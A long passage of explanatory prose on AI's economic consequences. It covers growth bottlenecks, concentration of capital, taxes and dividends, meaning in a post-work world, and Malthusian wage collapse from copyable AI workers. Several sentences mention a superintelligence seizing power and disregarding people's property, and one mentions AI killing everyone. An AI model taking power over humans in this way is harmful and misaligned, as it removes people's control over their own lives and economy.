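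Work that AI can't do is a bottleneck, which can allow a burst of very fast growth but rule out a lasting explosion. If a product takes 100 hours of work and AI learns to do 90 of them almost instantly, people still have to do the other ten, so output per worker rises tenfold and then stops rising. If that happened over ten years, growth would average 26% a year, which is nearly explosive, before falling back. If AI could do 99 of the hours, output per worker would rise a hundredfold.

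Economic history supports the objection. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them. But the forecast is about machines that can run without people, and all those estimates come from economies where machines needed people to run them.

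Erdil and Besiroglu reply that critics rarely say how much growth a particular bottleneck would allow. They also argue that critics who expect some tasks to remain for humans are often not imagining AI that can do every job. They take regulation and limits on land, energy and capital more seriously, though they think holding AI back for long would require lasting cooperation between countries. Amodei has similarly argued that AI companies look for the weaknesses in each model and train the next one to fix them, so a task that only people can do this year may not stay that way for long.

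Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, raises a different obstacle: rapid progress makes machines obsolete. Suppose investors want a 5% return on a $100,000 robot. If the robot loses 10% of its value each year, it has to earn $15,000 a year. If better models halve its value in a year, it has to earn $55,000. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that machines lose value at a rate far below 30% a year, so faster obsolescence would directly affect their calculation. The point is probably weaker as an objection to growth than as a warning to investors, because an obsolete robot can still do as much work as before. It has lost value because progress has made a better robot available at the same price.

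Bottlenecks might benefit workers. If some essential tasks still needed people, wages for those tasks would rise sharply, and Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share of income could then rise too. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find a similar effect in a model where people still build the AI. The builders' wages rise faster than total output, doctors' and teachers' wages rise in line with it, and the wages of workers whom AI can replace fall. Wages in jobs that AI can't yet do are therefore one of the better early signs of which side is right about growth.

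### Whether the gains would reach most people

In 2024 Amodei was more confident that AI would produce cures than that people everywhere would get them. He thought perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. Smallpox campaigns had succeeded in such places, and some measures, such as releasing mosquitoes that can't carry malaria, don't require treating millions of people individually.

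He was less sure about incomes. His "dream scenario" was growth of 20% a year in developing countries, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He wrote that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present output per person in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of $2,000 per person, ten years at 20% gives about $12,400, close to China's level, but five years gives only about $5,000. If the population grew by 2.5% a year, the ten-year figure would fall to about $9,700.

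Amodei turned to the dangers in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios described as a sequel. He now treated growth of 10–20% a year as possible for the economy in general, but worried much more about who would benefit. He repeated his prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In earlier upheavals, farm workers could move to factories, and later generations to offices. Amodei argues that AI is different because it would also be good at most of the new jobs.

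Economists often answer that people could still trade with AIs that were better at everything. A lawyer gains by hiring a typist even if she types faster herself, because an hour of legal work is worth more than an hour of typing. In 2024 Amodei relied on this argument for the short run but warned that it would eventually fail. In 2026 he added that if AIs were thousands of times more productive than people, the trouble of dealing with a person could outweigh the value of the person's work. Wages might also be very low, possibly too low to live on.

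Amodei also worries about concentrated wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of American output, equivalent to some $600 billion today, and Elon Musk had passed that amount by January 2026. Amodei can imagine AI and chip companies worth about $30 trillion and personal fortunes of several trillion dollars. He fears that ordinary people would lose political influence once the economy no longer needed their work.

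### Why ownership could concentrate

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. When the rich bought more hammers, the return on each one fell, and wages rose because workers had better tools. They argue that robots that can work without people would remove this check on inequality. The owners of capital, who have historically received 20–40% of income in rich countries, would then receive nearly all of it.

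Incomes would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could raise the coefficient for income to about 0.95. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and owning a home would offer little protection, because an ordinary house doesn't help build or run robots.

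The gap would then keep growing. Imagine two families with equal fortunes that both earn a 20% return each year. One saves 80% of this income, so its fortune grows by 16% a year, while the other saves half, so its fortune grows by 10%. After thirty years the first family is five times as rich as the second, and after a century it is about 200 times as rich. The second family is still much richer than it was, since its fortune grew 17-fold in the first thirty years. Someone who started with nothing has only what others choose to give.

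Large investors can also buy shares that most people can't. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now, and many AI start-ups grow fastest while they are private. The outlook for poor countries is bleaker than in Amodei's dream scenario. They have been catching up by importing machines and know-how that made their workers more productive, and Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop once nobody needs the workers. Countries with plentiful energy or minerals might do better.

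All this assumes that machines can replace people in every job, that property rights last, that wars and reckless heirs don't break up the great fortunes, and that the rich don't become far more generous. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi says he thinks Trammell and Patel also assume, without stating it, that the world goes on supporting humanity at all. A superintelligence that had taken power would have no obvious reason to respect anyone's shares.

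Albrecht accepts that capital's share of income could rise a long way but thinks 100% is an extreme case. To reach it, either people would have to lose their comparative advantage in every task, or capital would have to grow without limit while still earning enough to satisfy investors. Any lasting shortage, such as of land, could stop that growth. He describes an intermediate case in which capital's share settles at perhaps 60% or 70%.

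That is a good objection to the claim that labour's share must fall to zero, but a much weaker answer to the worry about inequality. If 70% of income went to capital, and capital were owned as unequally as shares are today, the Gini coefficient for income before redistribution would probably still be above South Africa's record.

### Taxes and dividends

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive tax on capital or capital income would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. It would have to be global, because owners could otherwise move their robots and data centres to countries that didn't tax them. Patel wrote in a note introducing their essay that they saw no obvious solution. Taxes on land and minerals would be harder to avoid, since these can't be moved abroad, but they would miss most of the value of AI companies.

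Albrecht objects that taxing capital would hurt workers while they still had jobs. Investors would build fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines would produce and earn less. The best tax may therefore depend on how far automation has gone. A tax that makes sense once robots do everything could reduce wages if it came twenty years too early. But waiting would give owners of capital time to gain the political power to block it.

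Jackson and Kanik find that, before full automation, taxing the workers who build AI and paying the proceeds to those it replaces could leave every group of workers better off than before AI. If the aim is only to protect the replaced workers' old standard of living, the tax rate rises at first and later falls as the builders' growing incomes make the payments easier to afford. Sharing the gains equally would require the rate to keep rising. A tax on an AI monopoly's profits would not raise enough at first, because those profits start small while wages are already falling.

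The model makes taxes look better by assuming that everyone works the same amount however much the government takes. It also relies on taxing the high wages of the people who build AI. Those wages may not last, because AI is taking over a growing share of AI research.

Amodei supports progressive taxes too, possibly aimed at AI companies. He also suggests that firms keep paying employees whose work they no longer need, and that rich people give away much more. He and his co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He describes all these measures as stopgaps until people can redesign the economy with AI's help.

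A dividend would give everyone an income whether or not anyone wanted their labour. *AI 2040* includes one for citizens, and Amodei thinks a universal basic income might be a small part of the answer. Explosive growth would make such payments easy to afford. If world output grew 14-fold, a 10% tax would raise more than the world's output today, or about $20,000 a year for every person alive. If output grew 3% a year instead, the same tax would raise less than $2,000 per person after ten years.

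Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, usually one or two thousand dollars in recent years. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half during a budget crisis. Alaskans could vote against him, but people in a country with no AI companies to tax would have no vote over a dividend that depended on foreign governments.

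## Purpose in a world where human effort is not needed

Even with a dividend that paid everyone enough to live well, people might find life empty if nobody needed their work. The British economist John Maynard Keynes worried about this as early as 1928, in a lecture at a boys' school in Hampshire, according to The Japan Times (2024).

### Keynes's prediction

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. He thought this would satisfy people's absolute needs, which they feel whatever their neighbours have, but that relative needs, which people satisfy only by rising above others, might have no limit. Once their absolute needs were met, he expected people to turn to other things and share the remaining work, each working about fifteen hours a week.

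Keynes's prediction about income came true. Output per person is now about five times its 1930 level in Britain and about seven times in the United States. But working hours have fallen much less than he predicted. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom estimates that people work perhaps 25% less than in Keynes's day, which would turn a 48-hour week, roughly normal in British industry in 1930, into one of 36 hours. Keynes's fifteen-hour week would have meant a cut of almost 70%.

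Bostrom's explanation is that people mostly chose to consume more rather than work less, and spent much of the money on outdoing each other. For example, the owner of a 200-metre yacht wants a longer one once somebody builds one of 210 metres. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* puts more weight on inequality, since the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when hours stopped falling. Either way, the past century is a poor guide to a fully automated economy. People kept working because employers kept paying them, and people who want to consume more can't earn the money if nobody will buy their labour.

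Keynes feared that the change would cause a general "nervous breakdown", because evolution and custom had trained people to strive rather than to enjoy. He thought that most rich people without duties or ties had already failed to live well, though he based this on little more than his impression of them. His first remedy was three hours of work a day, which he thought would satisfy most people for a long time. His second was for people eventually to learn to value the present, unlike the "purposive" man, who always looks to the future and loves only his cat's kittens, or rather the kittens' kittens, and so on forever. Full automation would leave only the second remedy.

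### Deep utopia

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that people have developed superintelligence safely and used it well, and asks what they would then live for. The more familiar utopias are post-scarcity societies, where everyone has plenty, and post-work societies, where machines also do all the paid work. Bostrom goes further and considers a post-instrumental society, where human effort is not needed for any practical purpose, including private ones such as getting fit. People there could also alter their moods, desires and abilities at will.

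Bostrom calls the loss of jobs shallow redundancy. In deep redundancy, even unpaid tasks and pastimes lose their point. An accountant who loses her job can take up gardening, but under deep redundancy a machine would grow better roses and predict which ones she would like. For shallow redundancy, Bostrom recommends a culture that educates people for leisure, with more time for conversation, art, sport and nature. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, finds this proposal persuasive and notes that Bostrom considers shallow redundancy the easier problem.

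A few paid jobs might survive. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom names priests, prostitutes and politicians, because people may want a human in those roles even if a machine could do everything the human does. The writer Calum Chace points out in his review that some of these jobs would disappear if conscious machines arrived and customers cared only that the provider was conscious.

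Exercise and learning look safer than jobs, because nobody can do them for someone else. Bostrom argues that technology could still supply the results. Tiny robots could condition a person's muscles while she slept, and an AI could write Italian directly into her brain. Teaching her Italian this way would be extremely hard. The AI would have to read the strengths of up to trillions of connections between brain cells, work out what they encoded, calculate how to add Italian without damaging her memories or changing her personality, and then physically change the connections. Bostrom thinks only a mature superintelligence could manage this, so studying would stay useful for longer than most work.

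Someone who enjoys running or studying Italian grammar could still do so. But people usually do such things for mixed reasons, and may not know how much of their enthusiasm depends on the result. Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them shape.

### Bostrom's answers

Bostrom starts with pleasure, then adds other kinds of value for those who want more. He thinks people dismiss pleasure too quickly because they picture drug addicts, and that some would change their minds if they could try the pleasures advanced technology could offer. The next value he adds is "experience texture", his term for taking pleasure in something worthwhile, such as beauty or truth. For example, a listener with a better brain could hear far more in a Bach fugue than anyone can today.

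Some activities are also valuable in themselves, and people can invent goals that require them. Bostrom calls these goals artificial purposes. Golfers, for example, want to get a ball into eighteen holes, but only by hitting it with a club. People in utopia could likewise decide to cross an ocean under sail without help from any machine.

The last source of purpose Bostrom describes is other people. If a friend wants you to give a speech at his wedding, he may be disappointed to learn that an AI wrote it, however good it is. That gives you a reason to write it yourself. Traditions can also require human effort, since a village that sent robots to perform its rituals would not have kept them going. Bostrom also suspects that there are "quiet" values, such as honouring one's ancestors, which people overlook while they have urgent problems but might notice once those problems are gone.

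Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, treats these answers as a response to ever stricter rules against cheating, and finds some of them gimmicky. For example, one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbed Everest, just to give the climber a purpose. This complaint is fair for purposes that people invent for each other, but weaker against the wedding speech, which the friend wants for its own sake.

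Alexander also doubts that sport would survive. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could predict exactly how much each weightlifter would lift, and competitors with redesigned bodies would argue endlessly about what counted as an unfair advantage. He prefers an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing: zones without the technology of utopia, where a climber who falls really dies. People would have to decide whether to rescue someone who changed her mind at the bottom of a crevasse. Alexander suggests that politics, including settling such questions, could give people a purpose, though only if they had not handed government over to AI.

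A person may also have a purpose without having a meaningful life. Hammerton explains that, on a theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life must produce something good. Bostrom accepts that people in deep utopia would fail this condition, but asks why loving and appreciating what is good should not be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never shows how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure, so readers can't tell whether the gain would outweigh the loss.

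The blogger Bayesian Investor (2024) thinks the need for purpose may not be universal or permanent, since some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose and a person who lived for millions of years would probably change her mind about it several times. People who could edit their own desires could remove their desire for purpose. Bostrom discusses a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has rewired himself to love carving chair legs and has made hundreds of thousands of them. Bostrom thinks the character's life is boring even though he never feels bored.

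### Raising a child

Parenting is a harder case than golf because the result matters enormously to the child. The Independent quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligent AI could build a "perfect parent substitute", so that parents would slightly harm their children whenever they did the parenting themselves.

Imagine a machine that is better than a mother at every part of caring for her four-year-old daughter. It never loses its temper, detects an ear infection a day sooner, and would teach the girl to read within months. If the mother cared only about such results, she should let the machine take over, but parents have never had to be the best carers available. Nobody thinks a child should move in with the neighbours because they are calmer and have more books.

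Bostrom answers that the mother and daughter already have a relationship, and continuing it is valuable in itself. Replacing the mother with a robot would destroy that value even if the robot looked exactly like her and nobody noticed. The girl's wishes also count. If she wants her mother at bedtime, her mother has a reason to be there even if the robot tells better stories.

These reasons may not always hold. A child whom a machine has comforted since birth may ask for the machine instead of a parent. Bostrom's argument is also a stronger reason for a mother to stay with her child than for anyone to become a parent, since a couple have no relationship yet with a child they haven't conceived. The reasons are also weaker when going without the machine could cause serious harm. Most people would forgive a mother whose daughter learned to read a year later than she could have, but not one who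 turned the machine off and missed a case of meningitis.

One compromise is for a machine to watch for danger while the mother reads the bedtime story, even though she may read it badly. She would keep her relationship with her child but lose most of the responsibility, which gives many parents much of their sense of purpose. Twenty years of parenting would also fill only 2% of a thousand-year life.

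### Games, challenges and the experience machine

John Danaher, an Irish legal scholar and philosopher, is much more optimistic than Keynes about the end of work. In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, even if they enjoy it, and that society should hurry to automate it. He worries more about automation in the rest of life, where he thinks machines could leave people with little to achieve, make the world harder to understand, monopolise their attention, manipulate them, and turn them into passive recipients of well-being.

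Danaher considers two responses. People could merge with machines to keep up with them, but he doubts that this would be practical or as attractive as it sounds. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people pursue games and crafts in worlds that technology sustains. This resembles Bostrom's artificial purpose, but Danaher proposes it for a whole society whose efforts no longer matter much elsewhere. Such worlds would give people plenty to achieve but would do less to prevent manipulation, because whoever ran one could set its rules.

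Eliezer Yudkowsky, better known for warning that superintelligence would kill everyone, asked what would make utopia enjoyable in a series of posts called *Fun Theory*. His summary, *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), includes an objection to artificial purpose: a challenge feels less real when people could bypass it, even if they choose not to. Chess is evidence against this, since millions of people still play it even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and any phone can now do so. But chess was always a game, whereas a scientist who spent ten years looking for a cure that a machine could give her in a second would find it much harder to take the search seriously.

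Yudkowsky would therefore withhold some kinds of help. He wants people to grow stronger over time and rely on their own abilities, or on tools they understand. One brilliant video game after another would not be enough, because nothing in them would have lasting consequences. He would also keep far more capable minds away from the activities in which people try to excel, unless people change so that they don't mind being unnecessary. Superintelligence could set up fair and stable rules for everyone instead of managing each person's life.

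This would leave room for real failure, so Yudkowsky would also make the penalties milder. Touching a hot stove might still cause a painful blister, but a moment's inattention would not put anyone in a wheelchair for life. However, somebody would have to decide which kinds of help to withhold, and people who wanted that help might reasonably resent the decision.

In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) raised a more basic doubt about pleasure. He imagined a machine that would make a woman floating in a tank feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. She would choose her experiences in advance and then forget that they weren't real. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to do things and be a certain sort of person, not just feel as if they did. If he is right, pleasure and rich experience are not enough for a good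 life.

Surveys support him less clearly than philosophers once assumed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% of participants in one study and 71% in another refused to plug in. However, about a third of those who refused in the first study seemed to ignore the rules, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. People also tend to prefer whatever situation they are already in. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in the machine all along. Only 13% chose reality when it meant life in a maximum-security prison, but about half chose to stay in the machine even when he told them nothing about their real lives. His groups had only about 24 students each.

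Dan Weijers, who ran the study with the 84% figure, also asked what a stranger should do if she had already spent half her life in the machine. This time 55% chose the machine. Many people seem to value reality for its own sake, but probably far fewer than 84%.

Nozick's less famous "result machine" is closer to deep utopia. It would make any change in the world that its owner could have made herself. If she wanted to feed her town, the machine would feed it. Nozick found "their living of our lives for us" the most disturbing thing about such machines. Danaher's games partly escape this objection, because the players know they are playing and make the moves themselves.

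### Evidence from people without necessary work

Some evidence comes from a refugee camp in Bangladesh, where Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (*The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, 2022) randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees to paid survey work, weekly cash of the same value, or a control group. Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. In an earlier version of the paper (2021), the researchers reported that cash alone brought no improvement, although each weekly payment was more than twice what recipients had in savings at the start. The benefits of work went mainly to men.

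The experiment separates the effects of work from those of income unusually well, but Hussam and colleagues studied people who could not legally take formal jobs and had little else to do. The survey job gave them an activity and people to talk to. A choir or a football league might have had much the same effect, but the experiment did not include a group to test this.

Studies of unemployment in rich countries also suggest that people miss more than the money. In a 1998 paper based on a survey that followed German men through the 1980s, Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann found that unemployment reduced the men's satisfaction with life by much more than their loss of income could explain. Part of the reason may be shame. In 2014 Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied when they officially retired, although they had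 already stopped working. People would not need to feel this shame in a world where nobody had a job.

But shame can't be the whole explanation. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the closure of a textile factory had left most families without work. The villagers had far more free time, yet their library borrowing fell by about half and many gave up on clubs and politics. They were also very poor and had not chosen their leisure, so we may learn little from them about people with a generous dividend.

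People who have money when they stop working do better. In a 2018 study of older Americans, Aspen Gorry, Devon Gorry and Sita Slavov found that retirement improved mental health and life satisfaction. They used the ages at which people qualified for pensions to separate the effects of retirement from those of the ill health that often causes it. In Sweden, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw and found that large prizes had raised life satisfaction for more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller.

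Most lottery winners keep working, however, so few of them show what life without work is like. An earlier Swedish study found that winners earned only about $1,100 less per year for every $100,000 won. Retired people are a closer match, but they have careers to look back on, and their families and clubs often still need them.

Heirs may be the best comparison for children who grow up knowing they will never have to work. In 1993 Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen found that single Americans who inherited about $150,000 were roughly four times as likely to leave work as those who inherited less than $25,000. They used tax records, which don't show whether the heirs were happier.

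## The Malthusian argument

According to the Malthusian argument, AI could push wages below the price of a person's food. Most people depend on wages, though some, such as heirs and pensioners, can live without working because they own something or somebody else supports them. The argument is named after Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman who wrote in 1798 that population tends to grow until poverty stops it.

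### The classical model

In a Malthusian economy, population grows until the typical worker earns only enough to stay alive. Suppose output is Y = A·T^α·L^(1−α), where A is technology, T is the fixed supply of land, L is the number of workers and α is the share of output that goes to landowners. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one extra worker adds to output, which is (1−α)·A·(T/L)^α. This wage falls as L grows because each worker has less land to work on.

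When the wage is above the subsistence level, s, families raise more children. When it is below s, hunger and disease shrink the population. The number of workers therefore settles where the wage equals s, at L* = T·((1−α)A/s)^(1/α).

For example, in a valley with 100 fields, where a worker needs one tonne of grain a year, α is ½ and A is 2, the formula gives 100 workers, who grow 200 tonnes. They earn 100 tonnes and the landowners receive the other 100 as rent. Suppose a better plough doubles A to 4. At first the same workers grow 400 tonnes and their wage doubles to two tonnes. They can feed more children, so the population grows and the wage falls, until 400 workers are growing 800 tonnes and each earns one tonne again. Doubling A has quadrupled population, output and rents but left the wage where it began. If the number of landowners hasn't changed, each receives on average four times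 as much rent as before.

Farming societies roughly fit the Malthusian model. The Black Death killed at least a third of England's people in 1348–49. Labourers' real wages had about doubled by the middle of the next century, then fell again as the population recovered. In 2011 the economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor found that, in the year 1500, places with better land and a longer history of farming had denser populations but not noticeably richer people. The model fails for the past two centuries, when technology improved faster than population grew and richer families had fewer children.

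Korinek describes this as a change in the scarce input. In the Malthusian age, output depended on land (T) and labour (L), as in Y = A F(T, L). Land was scarce and the population could grow, so adding or losing one person made little economic difference. Industry made labour the scarce input, and machines that could do any job would end that scarcity. Land, energy and raw materials would stay limited, so housing and food might become more expensive relative to wages.

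### Workers that computers can copy

When a better plough raised wages, population growth took generations to bring them back down. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Robin Hanson, an AI researcher who later became an economist, imagined that engineers would learn to copy a human brain into a computer before they could write an equally capable AI from scratch. These copies would be workers who could multiply as fast as factories could build computers.

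Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who runs on a computer. An investor offers to lend a copy of her the money to buy its hardware. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find life worth living after paying for its upkeep and the loan. The copy is already a trained lawyer, so investors can repeat the offer for as long as it is profitable. Wages for contract lawyers then fall towards the lowest that any of them will accept. Even if most of her colleagues refuse to copy themselves, wages still fall, because copies of her replace them. Hanson expected a large share of all contract lawyers to be copies of this one woman.

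A company that owns an AI gains by running another copy whenever the copy earns more than it costs, so the number of copies can grow even if nobody values them for their own sake. If many companies do this, the price of the copies' work falls until it barely covers hardware and electricity.

That price could be far below what keeps a person alive. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), published by the research group Epoch AI, the economic analyst Matthew Barnett explains why the old floor under wages would disappear. Wages can't stay below subsistence for long while people are the only workers, because deaths make labour scarce and wages rise again. Machines that can replace people would prevent that scarcity, so wages could stay below subsistence.

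Suppose copies arrive in the valley, do the same work as people, and each cost a tenth of a tonne a year to run. Their number grows until the wage falls to a tenth of a tonne, which happens at 40,000 workers. Output rises from 800 tonnes to 8,000, and rents rise from 400 tonnes to 4,000. A person who works all year now earns a tenth of what she needs. The rents could feed ten times the valley's old population, but only if the landowners chose to spend them that way.

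Land may be able to support far more machines than people. A hectare of average wheat land can feed about 13 people. Covered with solar panels, the same hectare would generate roughly 500 megawatt-hours a year, enough for nearly 500 machines that each use as much power as a human body. Today's AI hardware uses more power than that. But Barnett thinks an AI no more energy-efficient than a brain would still produce more than a person for the same energy, because it wouldn't get tired or lose concentration.

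He puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125. These are guesses, and he gives reasons why wages could rise or fall at first. AI workers could multiply faster than the railways and factories they need, which would lower wages. Faster invention could raise them. He is more confident that wages will fall in the long run, because invention has physical limits. Even at 1% growth a year, productivity would increase by a factor of about 10^129 in 30,000 years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

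Barnett points out that comparative advantage, the reason a lawyer gains by hiring a typist slower than herself, would not guarantee people a living wage. Korinek compares workers to horses, which still had a comparative advantage after the combustion engine arrived but lost most of their economic value.

Rising wages would not show that the argument is wrong. In simulations that Korinek ran with the economist Donghyun Suh, wages first rise and then collapse before machines can do every job. If full automation takes five years, the collapse starts in the third year. Wages recover from a collapse only if there is an endless supply of tasks that machines can't do or that people choose not to give them.

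### Life among the emulations

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of this kind. He chose emulations, which he calls "ems", as his starting point so that he could apply ordinary economics and psychology to minds much like ours.

Competition selects the thousand or so people best suited to the work, and most ems are copies of them. The copies of each person form a clan, which advises its members, polices them and is legally liable for what they do. Ems tend to be workaholics with the ability of Olympic medallists or heads of state. They mostly do office work in beautiful virtual surroundings, with no illness or serious pain. Their wages barely pay for the computers they run on, so they work for at least half their waking hours.

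An em with a few hours' work to do can split off a temporary copy called a spur, which does the task and then ends or retires to a much slower speed. At any moment most ems are spurs. Hanson thinks an em would see the end of a spur as a choice about whether to remember the task, rather than whether to die. Ems who saw it as death would make fewer copies, so the more relaxed attitude would spread.

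The typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. The era might last only a year or two by the calendar, but ems would experience it as millennia. The economy might double every month, mainly because the number of ems would keep growing.

In Hanson's scenario, ordinary people live far from the hot, crowded em cities, mostly in comfortable retirement on their investments. If the economy doubled every month, it would be 4,096 times as large after a year. An investment of $10,000 that kept pace would grow to about $41 million, but someone with no savings would still have nothing. In 1994, Hanson advised readers to hold shares and property, and suggested that people sell part of their future wages in exchange for investments while those wages were still worth something.

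Hanson does not consider this world a dystopia. In his forecast, most ems remember agreeing to the purpose they were made for and are grateful to exist. They remember plenty of leisure and a long history of success, and most find it good to be an em. He also warns against trusting our first reaction, since our own habits would have shocked our ancestors, yet we don't think they make our lives bad. Subsistence need not mean misery, because a splendid virtual palace may cost an em hardly more than a bare room.

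But the ems are content partly because investors copied only people who would gladly work long hours for very little. Their happiness is still real, like that of people today who love demanding work, but their approval is weak evidence about whether the rest of humanity should want such a world. Ordinary people there survive and may live well, but they no longer make the important decisions, and society isn't run for their benefit.

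AI has arrived before human brain emulation, which nobody is close to achieving. The argument about wages requires only that computers can copy the workers, so it applies to AI too. Hanson's reasons for expecting the workers to enjoy their lives depend on their having human minds, so they may not apply to AI.

### The dream time

Hanson's *This is the Dream Time* argues that the rich world's present comfort is a brief exception. For most of history people lived near subsistence, and he expects most of our distant descendants to do so again. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, but our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Income growth must therefore almost stop, while any group that keeps having large families can grow until its members are poor.

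Robin Hanson calls our time a "dream time" because wealth protects people from the consequences of their mistakes. We can hold false beliefs and have few children without dying out. The descendants he forecasts, living closer to subsistence, would see the world more clearly. He expects them to be basically happy.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, though it gives no date. The claim about large families is weaker. One of his examples is the Hutterites, a religious community in North America whose families had averaged nine children for a century. A population of 50,000 that doubled every twenty years would pass eight billion in about 350 years. But Hutterite families have become much smaller since the 1950s, and children often leave the communities that raised them. Copies are different because each begins with exactly the original's values, including its willingness to make more copies.

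### Competition and enjoyment

Hanson's ems still enjoy jokes, friendship and love affairs because nobody understands their brains well enough to remove those interests. Hanson thought their era would end once engineers could merge minds or split off parts of them. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considers what competition might do after that.

Bostrom argued that evolution, though it produced people, may not go on producing things worth having. Play, art and conversation take time, and much of their evolutionary value may have come from impressing mates and allies. If digital minds could prove their abilities with a certified test instead, those that spent time on music would lose business to those that only worked. The economy might fill with minds doing endless drudgery to improve some measure of output very slightly.

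Consciousness might also disappear. A digital mind could replace its own way of planning or remembering with a standard module that worked better, then keep replacing other parts of itself. If consciousness depends on how the parts of a mind fit together, the result could be a hugely productive economy with no one in it able to enjoy anything. Nobody knows whether consciousness would be lost in this way, or whether a mind without it would be as capable. Evolution produced conscious animals, which is some evidence that consciousness is useful, but it worked with brain cells and could not swap in standard modules.

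Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, treats such losses as one case of a multipolar trap, in which competitors gain an advantage by sacrificing something they all value, so the others have to sacrifice it too. The essay takes the name Moloch, a god to whom ancient worshippers supposedly sacrificed children, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's unfiltered waste costs every farm $1 a month. If all of them run filters for $300 a month, each earns $700. An owner who switches off his filter earns $999 and leaves the others with $699. If all the owners switch off their filters, they earn nothing.

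Such traps haven't already destroyed everything people value, Alexander argues, partly because there have been spare resources and human bodies have limits. Even a cruel employer has to let workers sleep, and firms have to offer customers and staff something they want. Machines that don't sleep and that trade mainly with each other would remove these protections.

The blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that niceness would win if they were only 95% selfish. Lakes have pollution rules, and fishing villages have often managed shared waters well. As Zvi's title *Moloch Hasn't Won* suggests, the world is much better than the logic of Alexander's essay would lead one to expect. This is good evidence about people, who multiply slowly and can shame or punish a cheat, but weaker evidence about copies, because the few who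 refuse to cooperate could soon outnumber everyone else.

### How well the premises hold

The argument assumes that copying is nearly free, that nobody can coordinate to limit it, and that some essential resource is fixed.

Copying software takes minutes, but each running copy needs chips. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory that manufacturers ship through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on the best models, or billions on efficient open models. An agent that never stops works about four times as many hours as a full-time employee, so 171 million agents would work as many hours as about 700 million employees, roughly four times the American workforce. These agents can't yet do everything people do, and robots will be harder to multiply. The cost of a given level of AI performance has meanwhile been falling about 13-fold a year.

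Owners could also choose to make fewer copies. A company with the only AI lawyer would earn more by keeping it scarce and expensive. Hanson thought families of copies might also agree to limit their numbers. These limits would fail once rivals had an equally good lawyer or someone stole the original.

Coordination might be easier than it looks, because data centres need a great deal of power and few companies can make the most advanced chips. A government can find a large data centre more easily than it can detect a pregnancy. But every important country would have to take part, and each would gain by cheating. As chips and programs became more efficient, a hidden room could also hold more minds.

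Resources are finite, though growth may not reach their limits soon. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would take about 300 years to equal all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, it would take about 35 years. Greater efficiency could delay this, but waste heat would become a serious problem before that point. The faster AI makes the economy grow, the sooner it reaches the limits that make the Malthusian model apply.

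Settling space only postpones the limit. Settlers can't travel faster than light, so the maximum volume they can reach in t years is proportional to t³. Between years 1,000 and 2,000 it grows eightfold. A population that doubled every century would grow 1,024-fold in the same time, leaving each mind with 1/128 of the resources it had before. The maximum volume grows at a rate of 3/t, which drops below 1% a year after 300 years and keeps falling. Settlers at the frontier might be rich for a while, but not everyone in the crowded interior could get there.

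### A singleton or limits on copying

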